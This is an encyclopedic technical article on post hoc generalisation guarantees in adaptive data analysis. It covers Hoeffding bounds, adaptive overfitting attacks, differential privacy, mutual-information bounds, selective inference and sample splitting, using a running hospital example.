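# Post hoc generalisation guarantees in adaptive data analysis

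## Samples, populations and queries chosen after seeing answers

Adaptive data analysis is a field between statistics and theoretical computer science that deals with reused datasets, where the results of one analysis influence the choice of the next. Such reuse can lead to overfitting, in which a conclusion holds for the dataset but not for the population it came from. A post hoc generalisation guarantee is a property of the procedure that releases results from such a dataset. It means that, with high probability, someone who has seen everything the procedure released still cannot find a question on which the dataset and the population differ by much. Researchers have studied such guarantees since 2014, largely with tools originally built to protect the privacy of people in databases.

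### One question, two averages

The population is a probability distribution P over possible records, unknown to the analyst. The sample S consists of n records x₁, …, xₙ drawn independently from P. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month of discharge. Each record holds one patient's age, diagnoses and test results, and a label showing whether the patient returned. P describes all such patients, including future ones, and S might contain the records of 1,000 of them.

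A statistical query is a function q that gives every possible record a number between 0 and 1. It has an average on the sample and an expectation on the population:

q(S) = (1/n) · [q(x₁) + … + q(xₙ)]  and  q(P) = the expected value of q(x) for a fresh record x from P.

A classifier is a rule that predicts the label from the rest of the record. For a given classifier, let q(x) be 1 if it gets the label of x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then q(S) is the share of the 1,000 patients that the classifier misclassifies, which the hospital can compute. The hospital wants to know q(P), the true error rate, which is the chance that the classifier misclassifies the next patient.

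Michael Kearns introduced statistical queries in the 1990s to study learning from noisy data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that these queries cover averages, correlations between attributes and the error of any predictive model. Whole algorithms can also be broken down into sequences of such queries. In *Theory of Replicable ML*, Sorrell (2025) lists k-means clustering, principal component analysis and gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure behind most modern machine learning. Some papers let q range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so a gap of α on their scale is a gap of α/2 on the scale from 0 to 1.

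### Queries fixed in advance

For a query that the analyst chose without looking at S, Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the two averages lie far apart:

Pr[ |q(S) − q(P)| > α ] ≤ 2 · exp(−2α²n).

The reason is that q(x₁), …, q(xₙ) are n independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with expectation q(P), and the average of many such numbers rarely strays far from its expectation. Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability β and solving for α gives

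α = √( ln(2/β) / 2n ).

With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, this comes to about 0.043. If the hospital's classifier errs on 180 of the 1,000 patients, the hospital can estimate that the true error rate is between 13.7 and 22.3 per cent, using a method that fails for at most one sample in twenty.

For several queries there is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If the analyst writes down k queries before the sample arrives, the chance that any of them misses by more than α is at most 2k · exp(−2α²n), and the margin that holds for all of them at once becomes

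α = √( ln(2k/β) / 2n ).

With n and β as before, the margin is about 0.073 for 1,000 queries and only 0.094 for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of queries. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) identifies this logarithmic term with the Bonferroni correction, the classical adjustment for running many tests on the same data. Asking many questions therefore does little harm, provided the analyst settles them all beforehand.

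### The step that fails

A query is adaptive if the analyst chose it based on earlier answers from the same sample. Hoeffding's inequality bounds a probability over the random draw of the sample S, with the query q held fixed. It therefore holds for any single query chosen in advance, but it does not apply to an adaptive query, because q then varies with S. Each of the values q(x₁), …, q(xₙ) depends on the whole sample through the choice of q, so the values are no longer independent and their expectation need not be q(P).

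Smith (2017) observes in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* that two queries are enough to break the guarantee. The first query encodes the sample in the digits of its answer. Suppose there are a million equally likely types of record, numbered from 1, and the sample S again has 1,000 records. The first query gives type x the value 10 to the power −4x. The analyst multiplies the exact sample average by 1,000 and reads the decimals in blocks of four. The first block is the number of times type 1 occurs in the sample, the second is the count for type 2, and so on, so the analyst now knows S completely. The second query takes the value 1 on every type that occurs in S and 0 on all others, so its sample average is 1. Its population value is at most 0.001, since at most 1,000 of the million types occur in S. The two values differ by at least 0.999, far more than the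 margin of 0.043.

Nobody publishes averages to four million decimal places, and allowing only queries with values 0 and 1 rules out the trick. The same difficulty then builds up more slowly, over several rounds of queries. With 1,000 records, the exact average of such a query is one of 1,001 numbers, so an analyst with a settled strategy has one possible first query, 1,001 possible second queries and about a million possible third ones. The strategy determines this whole tree before the sample arrives, so the union bound applies, but it has to cover every query in the tree, including those the analyst never asks. Two rounds therefore give the same margin as about 1,000 fixed queries, which is 0.073. The margin is 0.18 for ten rounds and 0.59 for a hundred, which is close to no information about a quantity between 0 and 1. These figures are upper limits, and the actual errors could in principle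 be much smaller. However, an analyst can cause large errors with ordinary yes-or-no queries by combining many weak clues about the sample into one final query.

### Adaptivity in ordinary practice

The tree of unasked questions is also central to a well-known diagnosis of unreliable research. In *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that a published p-value (the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect) can be invalid even when the researcher ran a single test and was not fishing for a result. This happens when different data would have led the researcher to a different, equally reasonable test, a situation Gelman and Loken called a "garden of forking paths".

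A standard case is variable selection followed by regression. The statistician David Freedman simulated data in which the explanatory variables had no relation to the outcome, fitted an equation, dropped the variables that looked insignificant and fitted the rest again. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, recounts that the second fit showed significant relationships. The variables that survive the first fit are the ones that happen to correlate with the outcome in this sample, and because the second fit uses the same sample, those chance correlations look like evidence. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) makes the general point that textbook significance levels don't account for all the analyses one could have carried out or omitted.

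A similar problem occurs in machine learning. Developers set aside part of their data as a validation or holdout set and measure a model's accuracy on it. The first measurement is sound because the model was built without those records. But developers then adjust the model's settings, measure again and keep whichever settings scored better. After many rounds, the settings reflect the quirks of the validation set.

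Adaptivity is harder to prevent when research groups share data, because it can arise without anyone being careless. One group publishes a finding from a public dataset, and a second group reads the paper and tests a follow-up idea on the same records. Bassily and colleagues regard adaptivity as essentially unavoidable in this setting. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data, protects a single study well enough. It does much less for the second group, because its plan is already based partly on a finding from the same records.

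The standard remedy is to collect fresh data for every new question. Where that is too expensive, an analyst can split the sample into k parts and use one for each question. With 1,000 records and ten questions, each part has 100 records and the margin for all ten answers grows from 0.055 to 0.17. Some studies have too little data even for this. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, mention genetic studies of rare diseases, which often have a few hundred patients and millions of positions in the genome to examine.

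### The problem as a game

Statisticians had long used corrections for particular cases, mostly one round of selection followed by one known test. In work that appeared online in 2014 and at a conference in 2015, Dwork and co-authors posed the general problem of how many adaptively chosen statistical queries a procedure can answer correctly from n records. Hardt was also part of that team, and in parallel work he and Ullman described the setting as a game between an analyst, who chooses the queries, and a mechanism, the algorithm that holds the sample and answers them.

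1. The analyst chooses a population P, which stays the same throughout.
2. The mechanism receives a sample S of n independent records from P. The analyst does not see S.
3. In each of k rounds, the analyst submits a query, which may depend on all earlier queries and answers, and the mechanism returns a number.

The transcript is the full list of queries and answers. The mechanism succeeds if every answer in the transcript is within α of the query's population value q(P), and a good mechanism fails with probability at most β for any population and any analyst. *Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith and Ullman, 2025) gives the example of a data science competition, in which the competitors are the analyst, the organiser's scoring program is the mechanism, each submitted classifier is a query and its score is the answer. In a laboratory, the mechanism may be just a spreadsheet that returns exact averages.

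The analyst may choose the population, even though the aim is to learn about it, and is assumed to want the mechanism to fail. Real analysts choose their next question by hunch, habit and conversation, and no one has a usable model of that process. These assumptions avoid the need for one, because a bound that holds against every analyst, including a malicious one who knows everything except which records are in S, also holds for real analysts. The bound is pessimistic in that a mechanism may do far better with people who are not trying to break it. The adversarial form is still standard, and Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) use it in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*

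### Differential privacy

The first general answers came from a definition that cryptographers and database researchers had devised in 2006 for a different purpose. Differential privacy limits how much a change in one person's record can affect what an algorithm releases. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two samples S and S′ that differ in a single record and every set O of possible outputs,

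Pr[ M(S) ∈ O ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(S′) ∈ O ] + δ.

The probabilities come from M's own random choices. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome that has a 10 per cent chance on one sample has at most about an 11 per cent chance on the other. A positive δ adds a small allowance to this limit, so the definition is strictest when δ is zero.

Suppose the hospital publishes how many of its 1,000 patients returned. Publishing the exact count violates the definition, because changing one patient's label always changes the count, for example from 180 to 181. If the hospital first adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric, sharply peaked curve) of scale 10, the release satisfies the definition with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. The published share is then typically off by about one percentage point.

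To overfit, an analyst needs information about which records happened to be in S. An output that hardly depends on any one record provides little of this information, but it can still show what the records have in common, which is what the analyst wanted to learn. Bassily and colleagues credit the computer scientist Frank McSherry with first suggesting this connection between low dependence on individual records and protection against overfitting, in 2008 or earlier.

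Suppose an analyst picks a query q after interacting with a differentially private mechanism, and one record xᵢ of the sample is swapped for a fresh record from P before the interaction starts. By the definition of differential privacy, this swap barely changes the probability that the analyst picks any given q. After the swap, the original xᵢ has no influence on the choice of q, so the expected value of q(xᵢ) equals that of q(P). The two expected values must therefore have been close before the swap. Averaging over all n records shows that the expected values of q(S) and q(P) differ by at most e^ε − 1 + δ, or about 0.105 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.

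The argument treats the analyst's choice as the output of a private algorithm. It can do so because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private output without looking at the data again is also private. Older notions of stability in learning theory also limited the effect of changing one record, but they generally lacked this property. The property matters in an adaptive setting because, as Smith puts it, "the analyst ends up being part of the mechanism".

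Dwork and colleagues say the bound on expectations was folklore among specialists before their paper. It is too weak for their purpose because positive and negative gaps can cancel in an expectation, and even a small average gap allows occasional samples on which the analyst finds a badly misleading query. They had to prove that such samples are rare.

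## What the guarantee says and what it leaves out

Unlike a bound on the average gap, post hoc generalisation limits how often an analyst can find a badly misleading query. Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2016) defined the property in *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees*, where they called it "robust generalization". They began with a weakness in learning theory's existing notion of generalisation.

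### A learner that hides its training set

Ordinary generalisation concerns a single query. A learning algorithm receives the sample S and outputs a classifier h. Let q_h be the query that marks the errors of h, so that q_h(S) is its error rate on the sample and q_h(P) its true error rate. The algorithm generalises with parameters α and β if, for every population P,

Pr[ |q_h(S) − q_h(P)| ≤ α ] ≥ 1 − β.

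The definition places no condition on any other query, so, as Cummings and colleagues point out, it permits a learner to write its entire training set into the classifier. Suppose the hospital's learner always outputs the same rule, "no patient returns", as a computer program with a comment listing the 1,000 patients in S. This learner generalises in the ordinary sense, because the rule does not depend on the sample and Hoeffding's inequality therefore puts the two error rates within 0.043 of each other for all but one sample in twenty.

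Anyone who opens the file can still form the query "is this record on the list?". Its sample average is 1, but its population value is close to 0 if the records are so detailed that a new patient almost never matches an old one in every field. Some real methods expose their training data just as directly. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier contains its training records because it labels a new patient by looking up the most similar old ones.

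### The definition, term by term

The form now in common use comes from Nissim, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization*. Their queries range from −1 to 1; on the scale from 0 to 1 the definition reads as follows. A mechanism M satisfies (α, β)-post hoc generalisation if, for every population P and every algorithm A that takes the output of M and returns a query q,

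Pr[ |q(S) − q(P)| > α ] ≤ β.

Here A computes q from M(S) alone.

The condition covers every population P, so the mechanism has to work without assumptions about the shape of P, such as that measurements follow a bell curve. P also comes before A in the definition, so A can differ for each population and may even know P exactly.

The algorithm A stands for anything done with the output after its release, such as another group's reanalysis or a journalist's misreading. A may use unlimited computing time, although a weaker version of the definition covers analysts with realistic computing power. The only restriction is that A receives M(S) and not S, so the definition doesn't cover an analyst who also has the raw data.

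The probability covers the draw of the sample and the random choices of both M and A. It describes the procedure before anyone runs it, so a particular release can be worse. For example, a mechanism might publish the whole sample with probability 0.05 and otherwise publish nothing. With 1,000 records, it satisfies the definition for α = 0.1 and a β barely above 0.05, because a reader who receives nothing has to choose a query blindly, and the query's sample and population values then differ by more than 0.1 only about four times in a billion. But a reader who receives the whole sample knows that the guarantee has failed this time. Values of β that are acceptable in a significance test are therefore too large for a mechanism that many people will rely on.

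Cummings and colleagues split the failure probability in two. With probability at least 1 − ζ the sample is good, meaning that the analyst finds a misleading query on it with probability at most γ. This version implies the joint one with β = ζ + γ. Conversely, if the joint failure probability is at most β, then the samples on which the analyst finds a misleading query with probability above √β have total probability at most √β. The joint version therefore implies the split one with ζ = γ = √β, so that ζ + γ = 2√β.

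### Answers and their accuracy

For a mechanism that plays k rounds against an analyst, Nissim and colleagues require that, for every analyst,

Pr[ |q_j(S) − q_j(P)| > α for some j from 1 to k ] ≤ β.

This version is closely related to the one for a single output. An analyst may compute the last query from everything that came before, so the condition for k + 1 rounds covers any query derived from a k-round transcript. Conversely, applying the single-output condition to the transcript gives each of the k queries a failure probability of at most β, so by the union bound the probability that any of them fails is at most kβ.

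The answers a₁, …, a_k do not appear in the condition. Accuracy is a separate property with two forms. Population accuracy is the mechanism's goal in the game: except with probability β, every answer a_j lies within α of q_j(P). Sample accuracy is the same condition with q_j(S) in place of q_j(P). Sample accuracy is easy to check, because the mechanism holds the sample. The analyst wants population accuracy, and the triangle inequality connects the two:

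|a_j − q_j(P)| ≤ |a_j − q_j(S)| + |q_j(S) − q_j(P)|.

Sample accuracy bounds the distance between the answers and the sample averages, and post hoc generalisation bounds the distance between the sample averages and the population values. If the first distance is at most 0.02 and the second at most 0.05, the answers are within 0.07 of the population values. The probability that this combined bound fails is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities.

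With only the single-output condition, this argument seems to multiply the failure probability by k. Bassily and colleagues avoid much of that increase by using a monitor, an imaginary analyst who knows P, reads the finished transcript and picks the query whose answer is furthest from its population value. The monitor does not need to see S, because the answers are in the transcript. The single-output condition therefore applies to the query it picks, and if that answer is accurate, so are all the others. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) uses the same device to reduce k rounds to one query chosen from the output. Theorems that derive population accuracy from sample accuracy and a stability property such as differential privacy are called transfer theorems.

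A mechanism can have post hoc generalisation without accuracy. If it answers 1/2 to every query, it reveals nothing about the sample S, so the analyst's queries are effectively chosen independently of S. For a query derived from the transcript, the average on S then differs from the population mean by more than 0.043 on at most one sample in twenty. But the answers are useless, since a query that is 0 on every record gets an answer that is wrong by 1/2.

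For the reverse case, suppose a mechanism with 1,000 records uses the first 500 to answer queries by some method with population accuracy. It rounds each answer to three decimals, then encodes the other 500 records in the digits that follow. The extra digits change each answer by less than 0.001. They also do not help an analyst overfit to the first 500 records, because the revealed records are independent of those. Every answer therefore remains accurate for the population. But the analyst can form the query "is this record among the 500 revealed?", which has an average of at least 0.5 on the full sample and a population value near 0. Rounding also matters in more ordinary settings. Nissim and colleagues note that the basic accuracy bound for a mechanism that returns sample averages depends on it.

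This mechanism lacks sample accuracy because its answer to the last query is near 0, while the sample average is at least 0.5. If a mechanism has both sample accuracy and population accuracy, q_j(S) and q_j(P) are both close to a_j and so to each other, which is post hoc generalisation for the queries in the transcript. Any two of the three properties therefore imply the third, with a tolerance equal to the sum of the other two. Papers differ in which properties they require. *Making Progress Based on False Discoveries* (2022) defines accuracy first and treats post hoc generalisation as a further condition that is only sometimes part of the problem.

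### Misleading queries that exist and that someone can find

Post hoc generalisation does not mean that sample and population agree on every query. For a given sample, the query with the largest gap takes the value 1 on exactly the record types that are more frequent in S than in P. If there are N possible types, the expected size of this gap is at most ½ · √(N/n). With ten types and 1,000 records, this bound is 0.05, so even an analyst who can see the whole sample is unlikely to find a query with a large gap. Statisticians call such close agreement across all queries uniform convergence.

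This is rare with realistic data. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about a million types, and a sample must then have about 105 million records for the same formula to guarantee a largest gap of 0.05. With a sample of 1,000, the query "is this record in S?" can have a gap close to 1 for every possible sample S. Nissim and colleagues therefore describe the interesting case as one in which misleading queries exist but nobody can find them from the output.

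An analyst can find queries whose answers differ between the sample and the population only if the output changes what one should believe about the records. *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization* (2019) compares the distribution of a record before the release with its distribution given the output, and counts the output as harmful if the two are far apart. For example, if a hospital releases a program with a list of its 1,000 sampled patients appended, a record from the sample must belong to one of those patients, whereas before the release it could have belonged to any patient at all. The paper's condition, local statistical stability, requires harmful outputs to have small probability. For mechanisms whose answers are accurate on the sample, this condition is necessary and sufficient for generalisation under adaptive queries, up to a small technical caveat.

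Even a mechanism that reveals nothing cannot make α arbitrarily small. The analyst may ignore the output and name a query that is 1 for exactly half the population. Its sample average then behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, and Cummings and colleagues use a standard lower bound for such shares:

Pr[ share of heads ≥ 1/2 + t ] ≥ (1/15) · exp(−16nt²), for t up to 1/8.

Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for t shows that α must be at least of the order of √(ln(1/β)/n), the same order as in Hoeffding's inequality. For 1,000 tosses, the share of heads differs from one half by more than about 0.031 in one series out of twenty, so no mechanism with 1,000 records and β = 0.05 can have an α much below 0.031. For a mechanism with constant output, Hoeffding's inequality gives an α of 0.043.

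Two averages between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1, so every mechanism satisfies the definition with α = 1 and β = 0, even one that publishes the entire sample. Every mechanism also satisfies it with β = 1, for any α.

### Further processing of the output

Like differential privacy, post hoc generalisation is closed under post-processing, with α and β unchanged. Cummings and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose M satisfies the guarantee, but applying a procedure B to its output gives a result that does not. Some analyst A could then use B's result to find, with probability greater than β, a query with a gap above α. But running B and then A is an algorithm that takes M's output and returns a query, and the definition covers all such algorithms, so no such B can exist.

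Once an output is covered by the guarantee, people can round it, plot it or train a model on it without weakening the guarantee. Ordinary generalisation lacks this property because it covers only the query that corresponds to the learner's own classifier, and a reader who extracts the hidden list uses a different query. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022) notes that uniform stability, a standard condition in learning theory, is not closed under post-processing either. Cummings and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that most classical stability notions measure change by the distance between two outputs. A difference in the tenth decimal of a parameter is tiny by that measure, but that digit may reveal a record.

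Closure under post-processing applies only while nobody consults the sample again. A second release from the same records is not post-processing of the first, and releases that each meet the guarantee can fail to meet it when combined. Of the three notions that Cummings and colleagues compare, post hoc generalisation is the weakest and perfect generalisation the strongest, with differential privacy in between.

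### Bounds on the expected error

A different approach measures how much the analyst's choice depends on the sample. The mutual information I(S; W) between the sample S and an output W is zero if the two are independent, and at most ln m if W is one of m options. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who looks at the results of m analyses and reports one of them. They show that the mutual information between the choice and the results limits the bias, meaning the average amount by which the reported value exceeds or falls short of the true one. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extend the result to infinitely many options and state it in terms of the whole sample. For a query q that an analyst derives from W, with values between 0 and 1, it becomes

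|expected value of q(S) − q(P)| ≤ √( I(S; W) / 2n ).

The proof compares the real pair of sample and query with an imaginary pair in which the query comes from another, independent sample, so that the expected gap is zero. If Δ is the expected gap in the real pair, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives I(S; W) ≥ λΔ − λ²/(8n) for every number λ. Setting λ = 4nΔ gives the bound I(S; W) ≥ 2nΔ².

Suppose the hospital tries 2,000 ready-made classifiers on its 1,000 patients and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The mutual information is at most ln 2,000, or 7.6, and the bias is at most 0.062. If the hospital instead picks at random among the 100 best, the mutual information is at most ln 20 and the bias at most 0.039. The bound also depends on the population. If one classifier is so good that it makes the fewest errors on 99 per cent of samples, the choice carries little information about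 any particular sample, and the bias is at most about 0.008. Russo and Zou stress that differential privacy, by contrast, has to protect against the worst population and the worst analyst. For the largest of many independent, normally distributed estimates with no real effect behind them, their bound approaches the true bias as the number of estimates grows.

Like post hoc generalisation, the bound survives post-processing, because nothing computed from W can contain more information about S than W does. Information also adds up in an orderly way over several rounds. What is missing is control over rare failures. Xu and Raginsky do derive a version that holds except with probability β, with

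α = √( (2/n) · ( I(S; W)/β + ln(2/β) ) ).

The proof uses a thought experiment in which a monitor picks the worst of about 1/β independent runs of the procedure. If a single run failed with probability above β, the worst run would fail more often than not. But the runs together carry only about I/β of information, which limits the expected error of the worst run and therefore how often a single run can fail. For the hospital's 2,000 classifiers and β = 0.05, the formula gives α = 0.56. The union bound, which applies because the classifiers existed before the sample was drawn, gives 0.075.

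The division by β reflects a real weakness of mutual information as a measure of safety. Suppose each record is equally likely to be any of a million types, and a mechanism publishes all 1,000 records with probability 0.001 and otherwise publishes nothing. Its mutual information is 13.8, so the bias is at most 0.083, and is in fact no more than about 0.001. Yet in one run in a thousand, a reader can use the published records to construct a query with a gap of nearly 1. Xu and Raginsky also bound the expected absolute gap by √((I + ln 2)/2n). Positive and negative errors cannot cancel in this bound, but it still allows rare, large errors like this one.

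Applying any of these bounds requires knowing or limiting the mutual information, which depends on the unknown population. The mutual information can be infinite for deterministic algorithms, as noted in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023), and the bound then guarantees nothing.

### Selective inference in statistics

Statisticians have worked on the same problem for decades, calling it selective or post-selection inference. They usually aim for a valid confidence interval or test for a quantity chosen using the same data, and two approaches are prominent.

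*Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) covers linear regression in which the analyst first selects some of p explanatory variables and then estimates their coefficients. A variable's coefficient has a different meaning in each model that contains it, so there are up to p · 2^(p−1) possible coefficients, or about ten million for 20 variables. Berk and colleagues widen the usual intervals until, with 95 per cent probability, all of them contain their true values at once. These include the intervals for the selected coefficients, which are therefore valid whether the analyst followed a formal rule, glanced at a plot or deliberately hunted for significance.

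This approach makes it unlikely that a misleading interval exists anywhere in the class. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the analyst has seen, and the analyst may even hold the raw data, which post hoc generalisation does not allow. However, the method covers only a restricted class of questions, and it assumes that the values of the explanatory variables are fixed, that the errors are normal with equal variance, and that a separate estimate of that variance is available. It does not require any of the regression models to be correct. The width of the intervals grows at a rate between √(log p) and √p, depending on how the variables relate to one another. For the class of all statistical queries, a similar approach would be uniform convergence, which requires enormous samples.

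The second approach conditions on the selection. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, illustrate it with scientists who each measure one effect with a standard error of 1 and follow up only results whose absolute value exceeds 1. Under the standard test, an effect counts as real if that value exceeds 1.96, which gives a false positive for 5 per cent of all null effects (those that are zero). Among the null effects that the scientists follow up, the rate is 16 per cent, because the small results have dropped out. Raising the threshold to 2.41 brings this rate back to 5 per cent. Splitting the data, with one part used for selection and the other for the test, also controls the rate, but Fithian and colleagues show that conditioning on the selection alone leaves more information for the test.

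A conditional guarantee is stronger than post hoc generalisation in one respect, because it holds separately for each question, given that the analyst asked it. Under post hoc generalisation with β = 0.01, a question that is asked on one sample in a hundred can be misleading every time. A smaller β removes most of this difference. If β is one in a million, the same question can be misleading in at most one in 10,000 of the cases where it is asked.

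Conditioning, on the other hand, requires a precise description of the selection. Russo and Zou object that the candidate models and the selection rule must be mathematically tractable and settled before anyone looks at the data, which excludes most exploratory work. Nissim and colleagues add that the calculations can be infeasible, and that the methods they know of can't estimate accuracy before the experiment and so don't help in designing it. Specialists also still debate what to condition on. *Sampling models for selective inference* (García Rasines and Young, 2025) discusses how conditioning on the selection event competes with an older principle of classical statistics that also calls for conditioning, and proposes ways to resolve the ambiguity in some common settings.

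### Errors outside the guarantee

The guarantee accounts for samples that are unrepresentative by chance only through β, the failure probability it allows. *Improved Generalization Guarantees in Restricted Data Models* (2022) notes that the probability in a transfer theorem for differential privacy includes the draw of the sample, so the mechanism could be arbitrarily bad on a particularly unrepresentative sample. The output may give the analyst no sign of this. The guarantee also does not correct for biased data collection. If the hospital's records all come from one ward, P is the population of that ward, and agreement between q(S) and q(P) is no evidence about the other wards. If some patients appear several times, the records are not independent and the definition does not apply as it stands. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* extends the theory to certain kinds of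 dependence, and reports that known methods for non-adaptive analysis of dependent data do not seem to carry over to the adaptive setting.

The tolerance α is absolute, so the error it allows can be large relative to a small group. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have a certain disease and the hospital wants to know what share of them return. It can query the share of all patients who have the disease and return, then divide the answer by 0.01. An error of 0.05 in the answer becomes an error of 5 in the estimate, though the true share lies between 0 and 1.

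The guarantee also doesn't cover changes in the population. It compares S with the distribution P that produced it, but next year's patients may come from another distribution P′. If the probability of some event differs by 0.1 between P and P′, the true answer to a query can also differ by 0.1, and this error is in addition to α. Limiting what the analyst learns about S does not reduce it.

Finally, a correct statement about a population can still be a poor guide to action. Suppose patients who receive visits from a nurse return to hospital more often than others because doctors send nurses to the sickest. A large sample will measure this association accurately, and the association will hold in the population, but cancelling the visits could leave patients worse off. Selective inference has the same limit. Berk and colleagues confine their intervals to descriptions of association, and Fithian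 and colleagues note that regression cannot establish causal claims on its own.

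## Exact sample averages and other answers without added randomness

The simplest mechanism answers every query with the exact sample average q(S). Its answers have no error on the sample, so they can be wrong about the population only if post hoc generalisation fails. An analyst can cause this failure with roughly as many queries as there are records.

### A majority vote on random data

Suppose each record consists of a label and k features, all of them independent random signs (+1 or −1 with equal probability). The features have nothing to do with the label, so any classifier built from them is right half the time on the population. The analyst works in two stages:

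1. For each feature, the analyst asks on what share of the records the feature equals the label. If the answer is below one half, the analyst flips the sign of that feature.
2. The analyst then asks how often the majority of the k features, after the flips, equals the label.

In a sample of n records, the share on which a single feature agrees with the label differs from one half by about 1/√(2πn) on average. After the flips, every feature therefore agrees with the label on slightly more than half of the sample. With 1,000 records, the average agreement is 51.3 per cent.

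The majority vote adds up these small advantages. Count an agreement as +1 and a disagreement as −1. On a record from the sample, the k features then add up to k · √(2/πn) on average, with a standard deviation of about √k. The average lies √(2k/πn) standard deviations above zero, so the share of the sample that the majority vote gets right is about

Φ( √(2k/πn) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is 60 per cent for k = n/10, 79 per cent for k = n and 94 per cent for k = 4n. On the population the vote is still right 50 per cent of the time. With 1,000 records and 1,000 features the gap is 0.29, whereas the margin for 1,001 queries fixed in advance is 0.073.

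For small k the gap is about 0.32 · √(k/n), so it grows with the square root of the number of queries rather than the logarithm. Dwork and colleagues derive the same factor √(2k/πn) for normally distributed attributes and a linear model in place of the vote. They also point out that an analyst can do worse damage with exact averages. An analyst can reconstruct nearly the whole sample from a number of queries proportional to n, using a method that Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim published in 2003, and a single further query then has a gap close to 1.

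The attack resembles boosting, a machine learning technique that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that, unlike a boosting algorithm, the attacker cannot give some records more weight than others but can choose the weak classifiers freely.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a version of the attack for data science competitions that does not require looking at the data. A competitor submits k random lists of labels, keeps those that score better than chance and submits their majority vote. The attack still works if each score is off by up to 1/√n. The competition platform Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimals, which would guard against the attack only on test sets of more than ten billion labels.

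### Counting the possible outputs

The damage from the majority vote is limited because the final query depends on the sample only through which of the k features the analyst flipped. There are 2^k possible patterns of flips, and the analyst could have written down the final query for each one before the sample arrived. For 1,000 records and 1,000 features (with β = 0.05), the union bound over these 2^k queries gives a margin of 0.59, about twice the gap that the attack achieves.

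Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use this argument for any mechanism with a limited number R of possible outputs. An analyst without random choices derives one query from each output, which makes R queries in all, and these do not depend on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give the margin

α = √( ln(2R/β) / 2n ).

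If the analyst does make random choices, the bound holds for each possible outcome of those choices and therefore overall. Since it also holds for every population, the mechanism satisfies post hoc generalisation with these values of α and β. The bound is called a description-length bound because an output with R possible values can be written in log₂ R bits. With 1,000 records and β = 0.05, α is 0.073 for a 10-bit output and 0.19 for a 100-bit output.

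When an analyst runs several such mechanisms on the same sample, the numbers of possible outputs multiply, so the bits add up. The argument also works for statistics other than averages. If an error has probability at most p for each output fixed in advance, it has probability at most R · p for the output that actually occurs. This covers questions such as whether a model fitted to this sample selects the same variables as before, where a single record can change the answer.

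A short output is not necessarily differentially private, and a differentially private output can be very long. For example, a mechanism that publishes the label of the first patient in the file violates differential privacy, but the label is only one bit, so publishing it can at most double the probability of a misleading query.

### Rounded averages and split samples

Rounding removes the decimals in which a single exact average can carry the whole sample. Suppose the mechanism rounds every average to the nearest multiple of α, where 1/α is a whole number. Each query then has 1/α + 1 possible answers, and the tree of queries that an analyst might ask in k rounds contains at most (1/α + 1)^k queries. All of them have gaps of at most α, except with probability β, if

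n ≥ ( k · ln(1/α + 1) + ln(2/β) ) / 2α².

Rounding adds an error of at most α/2, so every answer is within 1.5α of the population value. The required sample size is on the order of k/α², up to a logarithmic factor. Rounding matters less for yes-or-no queries because their exact averages have only n + 1 possible values. Without rounding, the formula for these queries contains ln(n + 1) instead of ln(1/α + 1).

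Coarse rounding does not stop the majority-vote attack. With 1,000 records, nearly all the shares in the first stage lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so a mechanism that rounds to tenths answers 0.5 nearly every time. But the analyst can multiply each of these queries by 0.9, which moves its expected value to 0.45, the boundary between rounding to 0.4 and rounding to 0.5. The analyst can then tell from the rounded answer whether the share was above or below one half, which is enough for the attack. About 100 features are enough for a gap of 0.1 on 1,000 records. Rounded averages therefore need a sample of the order of k/α² in the worst case, and the bound above cannot be improved by more than a logarithmic factor.

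The natural baseline is sample splitting, with a fresh part of n/k records for each query. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the k queries give

α = √( k · ln(2k/β) / 2n ).

The table compares the errors that these methods can guarantee with 1,000 records and β = 0.05. The figures for rounded averages include the rounding error.

| Method | 10 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Exact averages, all queries fixed in advance | 0.055 | 0.064 |
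| Exact averages, adaptive yes-or-no queries | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Averages rounded to tenths, adaptive queries | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| A fresh part of the sample for each query | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Splitting also has practical drawbacks. Smith notes that the mechanism has to know k in advance and that research groups sharing a dataset would have to agree on the partition. If its answers are exact, splitting gives population accuracy but not post hoc generalisation, because the answers' decimal digits can reveal the records in the parts already used.

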